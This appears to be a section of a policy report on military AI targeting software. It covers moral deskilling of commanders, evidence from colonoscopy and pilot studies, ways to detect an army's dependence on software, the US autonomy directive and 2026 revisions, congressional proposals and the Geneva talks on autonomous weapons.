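In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) calls the loss of skill in moral judgement "moral deskilling". Following Aristotle, she holds that people get good at moral decisions much as they get good at a craft, by making them repeatedly and learning from others who already make them well. A supervisor who is fit to overrule a decision must therefore have practised making decisions of that kind. If machines take over these decisions, it is unclear where future supervisors would get the practice.

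Vallor applies this argument to target lists as well as weapons. Researchers at West Point developed a program that ranked people in terrorist networks by value as targets, and it tended to rank mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. If officers used such programs to decide whom to attack, whether to kill or capture them, and with what weapon, they might need little more than the technical skill to pass the results down the chain of command.

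She also considers the objection that soldiers already make snap judgements with no time for moral reflection. She replies that good snap judgements depend on expertise built up beforehand. Not every officer has it, but catastrophe becomes much more likely if nobody in the chain of command does.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, make a similar case about commanders in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They argue that officers who repeatedly defer to a system weaken their practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to work out what one ought to do in particular circumstances. They write that deference "can train dependence" even if the decisions get better, but add that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without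 Moral Restraints*, expects autonomous weapons to cause a similar loss, because soldiers normally acquire many military virtues by repetition on the job.

These arguments predict how habits will affect people. Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and Ringquist and Thompson decline to judge whether deskilling happened to Israeli leaders in Gaza. The argument also assumes that people stop deliberating when they use software. An analyst who writes down a reason for each of 50 decisions a week, and later learns which were wrong, might get more practice than one who finds five targets a week unaided. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, accepts that technology can also improve moral skill, but thinks that market and cultural forces do not currently favour this.

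Another article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, questions whether deskilling is a suitable concept here and objects that the debate confuses "the warrior" with "the soldier". Most soldiers never choose a target, so any loss of targeting judgement would affect a fairly small group of commanders and staff, though these are the people who make the decisions.

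### Endoscopists and pilots without their tools

The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists, who had 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

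The researchers did not assign patients at random to the two periods or report how long the doctors spent looking. More of the later patients were men, in whom the doctors found adenomas more often. This change should have raised the detection rate, which makes the drop more surprising, but other differences between the patients may have lowered the rate. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who sees several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone.

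*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway before they had such software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
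| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, but the margins of error are wide enough to include a drop of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Six doctors did worse after removal than at the start, five did better and two did about the same.

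The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people go back to working alone. That recovery would be little help to a headquarters if an enemy jammed its links or corrupted its data, because the staff would still be using the software every day when it happened, which is closer to the situation in the Polish study.

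The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* draws a hopeful conclusion from a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over the study's three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal.

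Airline pilots lose some skills and keep others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had nearly 18,000 flying hours on average, in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer switched off.

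The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thinking. None still practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that actively following what the automation does may help preserve the skill. They had no record of how well these pilots had navigated earlier in their careers, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

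Reviewing targets is almost entirely mental work, so the navigation results are more relevant. But war differs greatly from the conditions in these studies. Doctors can get laboratory results and pilots can see that they are off course, while a reviewer may never learn that a target was wrong. An enemy may also try to deceive the reviewer, which patients don't do to endoscopists. The studies measured detection and flying, not whether someone could still weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. The experiments with cadets and soldiers described earlier don't answer that question either, because they used short tasks and did not take a familiar system away. Loss of skill among target reviewers is plausible, and the studies of doctors suggest that it could begin within months, but they don't show how common or lasting it would be.

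### Staffs that could no longer do the work

An army can become dependent on AI even if every individual stays as skilled as before, because it may no longer have enough people to do the work without it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that many armed forces, including those of Japan and the United Kingdom, struggle to recruit and keep people and see AI as a possible way to cover shortages. The claim that 20 people with Maven matched a staff of 2,000 shows why this is tempting, but it does not show that the US Army has lost the ability to work without Maven. That depends on what happened to the other 1,980 posts.

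Suppose 200 analysts can find 50 targets a day by hand, 20 analysts with software can do the same, and the army keeps only 20. If the software fails, they will find five targets a day, even if they have lost none of their skill. If it takes a year to train an analyst, the commander cannot rebuild the old staff during a short war. A commander who learns that the software has a serious fault must either lose nine-tenths of the targets or keep using a list that nobody can check properly, and many would probably keep using the list.

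An armed force can lose methods when it loses the people who used them. A force that gives up its informants may need years to find new ones, and analysts who inherit a database may not know how their predecessors compiled it. A force can also become dependent on its supplier if only one company can repair or retrain the system. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations drawn up with 49 specialists, advises armed forces to keep a range of suppliers so that they are not locked in to a company whose priorities differ from theirs.

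So far, the evidence for organisational dependence mostly concerns motives and opportunities. Even the cut to US Central Command's civilian-harm team before the war with Iran followed a change in government policy, so software was at most part of the reason. Establishing dependence would require evidence that a staff could not do the work when it needed to.

### Agency shared between people and machines

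Bode argues that when people and software work on a decision together, agency, the capacity to decide and act, arises from their interaction and belongs to neither alone. She calls this distributed agency. She places different ways of working along a spectrum, according to how much room they leave for human judgement relative to the machine's output.

Bode objects that military planners tend to treat human and machine strengths as fixed when they assume that people will do what they are best at and machines will do the rest. Once software does the searching, for example, the analyst's job becomes watching for its rare mistakes, and people are bad at staying alert for those. Too much data, too little time and the desire to fight at machine speed all further increase the machine's role. The person may still take the blame for the outcome. Bode uses Madeleine Elish's term for someone in this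 position, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Distributed agency describes hurried target review well, but the concept is very broad. It also covers a commander with a paper map, who decides by interacting with something that other people designed. Distributed agency therefore does not imply dependence, and it certainly does not imply domination, since software can influence every decision without having any authority.

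The AutoPractices Project, which Bode leads, defines human agency in a way that is easier to apply. People must be able to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used. The officer who had 20 seconds to judge the bus on the dirt lot could refuse the strike, and so met only the last requirement.

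### Commanders have always depended on something

Commanders have never surveyed a whole battlefield themselves. They depend on staffs, maps and sensors, and it is fair to ask why software should be different. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a progression from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate when to release their bombs, to satellite-guided bombs for which an operator only enters coordinates. Pilots of the F/A-18 fighter keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the official manual, pilots should try to "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

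The catapult example shows that dependence can be the right choice. Every launch follows the same physics, the navy has a long record of launches to learn from, and failures are immediately obvious. Maps share these advantages to a lesser degree, because soldiers who find no bridge where the map shows one know the map is wrong. A program's rating of a man as a probable militant has none of these advantages. Militants change their behaviour to avoid detection, and killing the man does not reveal whether the rating was correct.

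The objection also has some force against human intelligence staffs, who have the same difficulty with ratings of people. But a commander who loses confidence in one intelligence officer can ask another. Software leaves the commander worse off if the army no longer has another officer to ask. Kahn accepts that over-reliance is a danger and wants armed forces to control it through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, which they can impose on their users more easily than a company can.

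### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that machines will make people more important in war. Georgia Tech's summary of their work divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction based on it, a judgement about the best way to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so people use more of it. This makes the good data and clear judgement that prediction needs more valuable, just as cheap printers increase the demand for ink.

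They made an earlier version of the argument in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*. They accept that machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, but they consider this rare in war. Even junior personnel would need to understand politics and local conditions to guide the AI. A clever enemy would then try to undermine those human abilities, or change the problem so that the AI's predictions no longer fitted.

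Goldfarb and Lindsay give good reason to think that armies will need judgement, but they do not show that armies will have enough of it. They themselves warn that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war. If automated prediction gives a headquarters ten times as many proposed targets and no more officers to review them, each target gets a tenth as much judgement, even though judgement has become more valuable. If they are right, dependence on machines does more harm, and it becomes less likely only if armies recognise the need for judgement and hire and train people accordingly.

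### Distrust is not independence

The Israeli experiments suggest that soldiers often distrust the software, but an officer with no other source of targets still has to rely on it.

Distrust may slow the process, however. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more growths with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and a few doctors found its sound signal especially annoying. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose much skill by having it. Sceptical officers may also keep up their own contacts and methods, if their superiors give them the time and money.

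### How an army could detect dependence

Armed forces could measure dependence with tests and records, and could do much of this in peacetime. They would need several measures, because each result can also have a harmless explanation.

| Measure | Possible sign of dependence | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance with the system switched off | Staff do much worse than before they had it | The task has become harder |
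| Detection of planted errors | Reviewers catch few of them | The planted errors were subtler than real ones |
| Share of targets that staff find by other means | It falls towards zero | The software finds many more, and other sources find as many as ever |
| Share of recommendations that people refuse | It is close to zero | The recommendations are very good |

A test with the system switched off should involve only the people who would be on duty in a war, because borrowing analysts from elsewhere would hide a staff shortage. Comparing their performance with that of a similar unit that never had the software would help show whether the task itself had changed.

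Casner and colleagues' study of pilots also shows how to plant errors. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the warning system and made the altimeter in front of each pilot lag. All 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 compared the altimeter with the others in the cockpit. The other five all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A test of target reviewers should therefore record what they do after they become suspicious, since a doubt changes nothing if the reviewer still approves the target. An army would need to plant at least 100 errors, because even with that many, a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. It would also need a reliable way to stop planted targets from reaching a weapon.

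The share of targets that people find without the software can easily mislead. Suppose informants and analysts find 40 of an army's 100 targets one year, and 50 of 1,000 two years later. Their share has dropped from 40 to 5 per cent, but they are finding more targets than before, and the army could still fall back on them. If they found only five of the 1,000, they would have nearly lost the ability to replace the software. Armies should track both the share and the number.

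The refusal rate means little without the software's error rate. If 10 per cent of the software's recommendations are wrong and reviewers refuse 2 per cent of all recommendations, they approve wrong recommendations in at least 8 per cent of cases, even if every refusal is correct. A higher refusal rate does not guarantee careful review either, because reviewers may be refusing correct recommendations.

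### Remedies and what they cost

Training without the software could help counter the loss of skill. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn staff work both with and without AI, partly because they may lose access to it in war. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of the thinking tasks. But pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better with the hidden faults. The researchers think this may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. A predictable yearly exercise in which the system shuts down would probably teach staff little about handling a system that stays on and gives subtly wrong answers.

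Vallor doubts that training in simulators is morally serious enough to form good judgement. This may be true, but armies cannot let officers practise on real people. Discussing past decisions, including ones that killed civilians, may be a reasonable substitute. Exercises also cannot replace staff who are no longer there. If an exercise shows that 20 analysts can find only five targets a day, the army has to pay for more analysts or accept that it would have far fewer targets without the software.

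Militaries can address the loss of independent information by keeping separate sources. The AutoPractices Project recommends cross-checking outputs and testing whether an interface could cause human abilities to atrophy. A second supplier can help if the first fails, but two programs trained on the same intelligence files may make the same mistakes. Informants and video analysts cost more and seem redundant most of the time, so they are easy to cut when a government wants savings. The planted-error results could help defend their funding if reviewers with access to these sources caught many more errors.

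Required review points protect the time people need to make a judgement. The AutoPractices Project suggests limiting the overall speed of decisions and requiring more human intervention where the risks are greater. For example, a rule might forbid anyone to approve a strike on a building until an analyst has looked at a recent image of it. This works only if the analyst can get the image and has the authority to stop the strike. Otherwise the rule only adds delay. Commanders will also want to suspend such rules in an emergency, so an army should record every suspension and require someone to renew it if it is to continue.

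These remedies are too demanding to apply everywhere. Vallor suggests limiting automation to tasks at which human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, while leaving soldiers plenty of opportunities to exercise their judgement elsewhere. Bode would worry less about machines that process data than about machines that nominate targets. On either view, a warship's crew may reasonably depend on an automatic gun against missiles, because no unaided crew could respond in time. A headquarters that depends on software to decide who is a militant has a weaker excuse, because people can do that work given enough staff and time. If it cannot keep another way of identifying militants, it should at least decide in advance to suspend attacks based on the software's ratings whenever the system is in doubt.

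## What do states require of human control, and what have they refused to agree?

The rules that states have written, and those they have argued about in Geneva since 2014, are mostly about weapons. Few official rules cover a headquarters that relies on software to decide who is a militant.

### What the American directive requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Its 2023 version, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

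The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. According to the briefing, people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and satisfy themselves that the use is careful and lawful, but they don't have to control it manually. A commander who studies an area, finds only military radars there and sends a radar-hunting drone over it for two hours can meet this standard without seeing any of the radars the drone attacks.

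Officials sometimes describe US policy as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how senior officials may approve fully autonomous weapons.

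The directive's more concrete rules require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. A weapon that acted during an attack like the fictional rescue vehicle, which took too long a detour and got approval afterwards, would break this rule. The operator's display must make clear which actions the person performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. Lawyers must review each weapon. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but gives no figure. Aiming for the lowest possible risk would, according to the directive, mean never attacking anything.

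### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons also need two approvals, one before formal development and one before troops receive them, each from three senior officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

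The exemptions follow the weapon's purpose as well as its autonomy, as these examples show:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun at a base that selects and fires at people | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle the pilot has marked | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches an area for radars and attacks them | Yes | Yes |
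| Land mine | No | No |
| Program that lists targets for an officer | No | No |

The two guns might use the same software. The exemption for local defence covers only supervised weapons that fire at objects, so it does not cover the gun at the base if that gun targets people.

The Pentagon may not have used the procedure much. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps no such weapon had reached the review stage, or developers had kept their designs within the exempt categories. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver and, each year until 2029, which lethal autonomous weapons it has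 approved and deployed.

The directive covers only weapons, so whether it applies to a program depends on where the program runs. If a program on a drone picks out possible targets and shows them to the operator, it is part of a weapon, and the directive's rules on testing and displays apply. Those rules don't apply if the same program runs at headquarters and fills a target list. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI do cover the headquarters version, and they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for staff who understand the technology, but the directive doesn't require a senior official to approve it.

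### A revision and a dispute with a supplier

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and results and take corrective action. This is a weaker requirement than judgment over the use of force, because the correction can come after a system has attacked the wrong target.

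A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the public may not see it.

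The memorandum followed a dispute over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon reportedly asked AI companies to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defence but current models were not reliable enough to run them. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk. A district court sided with Anthropic in March, but an appeals court ruled against it in April. The June memorandum told agencies to make sure no company could prevent the use of an AI system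 that troops depend on.

The Pentagon used Claude within Maven during the war against Iran, and recommending targets to people was not one of the two uses that Anthropic refused. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Claude inside an autonomous weapon.

### What the Senate committee proposed

Several members of Congress tried to write the directive's standard into law so that the Pentagon could not drop it. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy pilot, introduced one such bill on 4 June, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee then adopted a provision from Kelly as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*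 (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that most of the committee's wording came from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from Kelly's.

The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons and intervene in or end an attack, and a fail-safe would have to allow manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Nobody could use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

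O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the president's order by blocking the removal of people from the chain of decisions. Their claim seems too strong for the amendment's requirement of appropriate judgment, because the Pentagon could still decide what is appropriate. The duty to allow supervision and intervention could change more. Read literally, it would rule out a radar-hunting drone that nobody can call back once its link fails, while the 2023 directive permits such a drone after senior approval. The committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

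The register of near misses would be valuable because almost all public knowledge of these systems comes from attacks that killed the wrong people. The testing provisions look less secure because the committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of this was law by early December. The committee reported its bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the two, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass it. The June provisions will bind the Pentagon only if the final act contains them. Kelly himself voted against the committee's bill because of its cost and the administration's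 conduct of the war with Iran.

### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress debated the rules, the Pentagon began building an organisation to field far more autonomous systems. The Senate committee's bill would have created a combatant command for them, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced such a command, the Autonomous Warfare Command.

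Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass a law in time.

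The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheaper ones. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, does not mention human judgment. The command could still greatly affect human control, since it might set common training and decide how many drones one operator supervises. If it succeeds mainly at producing drones, each operator will probably have to supervise more of them.

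### What the Geneva conference decided

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They began discussing the subject in 2014 and handed it to a formal group of experts in 2017.

The experts have worked from a draft that their chair revised between rounds. Versions from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word most campaigners want. The drafts linked this standard to limits on a weapon's targets, area and period of use, and also called for training and measures to reduce automation bias. "Context-appropriate" leaves much the same room for interpretation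 as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news service Jurist. The 128 member states gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Only after the drafting will the states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. That claim is fair in that the experts now have a definite task, but a government that opposes binding rules can take part in all the drafting and still refuse to be bound.

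### Why states disagree

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The 98 include governments with rather different aims, and the Congressional Research Service counts only about 30 countries that have called for a complete ban in advance. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding instrument. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

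The United States preferred voluntary norms. Its government has argued since 2018 that automated identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to bystanders, so a ban could lead to more deaths. American officials have also said the country may have to develop autonomous weapons if competitors do. The argument about accuracy is plausible for a guided weapon aimed at a tank in open country. But it depends on tests in the places where troops will use the weapon, and voluntary norms do not oblige anyone to publish the results.

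Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper it also asked that humanitarian concerns be weighed against states' defence interests. Russia is right that distinction and proportionality apply whatever weapon an army uses. The supporters answer that those principles do not settle how much a commander must know before launching a weapon that will choose its target later.

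China's stated position falls between these camps. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover hardly any. It would allow a drone that finds and attacks people as long as a person could stop it, and indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. China could therefore support the ban without giving up much that its armed forces would want.

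The Red Cross said it regretted the conference's failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict all others by target, area, duration and setting. Its main reason, described in the first section, is that the person who activates the weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike. Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty, but puts more weight on accountability and dignity. It argues that commanders, programmers and manufacturers could all escape responsibility for an unlawful killing, and that a machine cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes.

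Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as other governments did on antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then adopt strong rules by majority. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one. A treaty without them might still discourage some manufacturers and customers, but it would not govern the armies with the largest programmes.

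### Voluntary commitments and allied policies

The main voluntary text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including decision support systems, so it applies to the officer with a target list, whom Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI systems to understand the systems' limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". But the declaration creates no legal duties, and nobody inspects the training.

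The United States and its allies word their standards differently, according to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The American standard is appropriate human judgment. A British defence publication of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and in related policy Britain promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility.

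These three standards could lead to different answers in a joint operation. Suppose an American unit sends a munition to hunt radars for two hours, and a British officer serves on the staff. The American commander's judgment about the area may be enough under American policy, but the British officer may have to ask whether anyone still oversees the munition in the second hour. Lawyers could probably reconcile the standards in most cases, because all three use the word "appropriate" and their wording alone rules out little.

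### Software that selects targets for a person

The strictest of these rules and proposals apply to weapons that attack without further human action. A force can avoid them by adding a person who approves each target, even if that person sees only a score and has 20 seconds to decide.

The House Armed Services Committee tried to close this gap in its version of the defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would have to write rules for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The rules would cover systems that plan operations, develop targets, choose munitions or recommend attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the proposal a "big change". Clark said planners used to work out how to destroy a given target,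 but now also ask software which targets are the right ones. Large planning staffs had built-in checks because they included people with different expertise, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system itself. A program that combines sensor data and selects targets would then fall under the same definition as a drone. This would also fit how faults spread, since one bad classifier at headquarters can do more damage than one in a single drone.

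International law offers some support for extending the rules. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. Some lawyers argue that software which shapes targeting is a means or method of warfare even though it can't fire a weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but many of its allies are.

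The objections are partly practical. Almost anything a staff uses can "materially influence" an attack, including a weather forecast or a spreadsheet of fuel supplies. If senior officials had to approve all of it, they would have little time for the programs that nominate people to be killed. Approval could also delay software fixes. If engineers corrected a targeting program every week and each review took a month, analysts would work with each fault for a month after engineers had fixed it. A rule like the directive's, which requires new approval only for substantial changes, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

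William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. Delay could hurt civilians as well as the armed forces, because the same rules might hold up a program that marks clinics and schools on planners' maps. Officers already have a legal duty to check each target, whatever advice they receive. Defenders of the present arrangement can cite that duty, but it does not give officers the original video, a second source or more time.

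Another objection is that governments that could not agree on weapons after 12 years would find it even harder to agree on software they use every day and keep secret. Adding such software to the Geneva talks could give opponents another reason to refuse.

A narrower rule seems more workable than either the House committee's wording or the present gap. It could cover only software that proposes particular people, buildings or vehicles for attack, not maps or supply programs. It would also need different requirements from a rule for weapons. Testing a program before release could not have revealed that the target entry for the school in Minab was years out of date, but a limit on the age of target data might have. A limit on how many targets one reviewer may approve in an hour would be equally useful, though it would not apply to a missile.

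Other states would find it hard to verify compliance. Their inspectors can examine a missile, but only the armed force's own records can show how long an officer looked at a screen and what was on it. Armies will not readily give such records to rivals. A legislature can demand them from its own army, so national law is a more promising place to start than a treaty.
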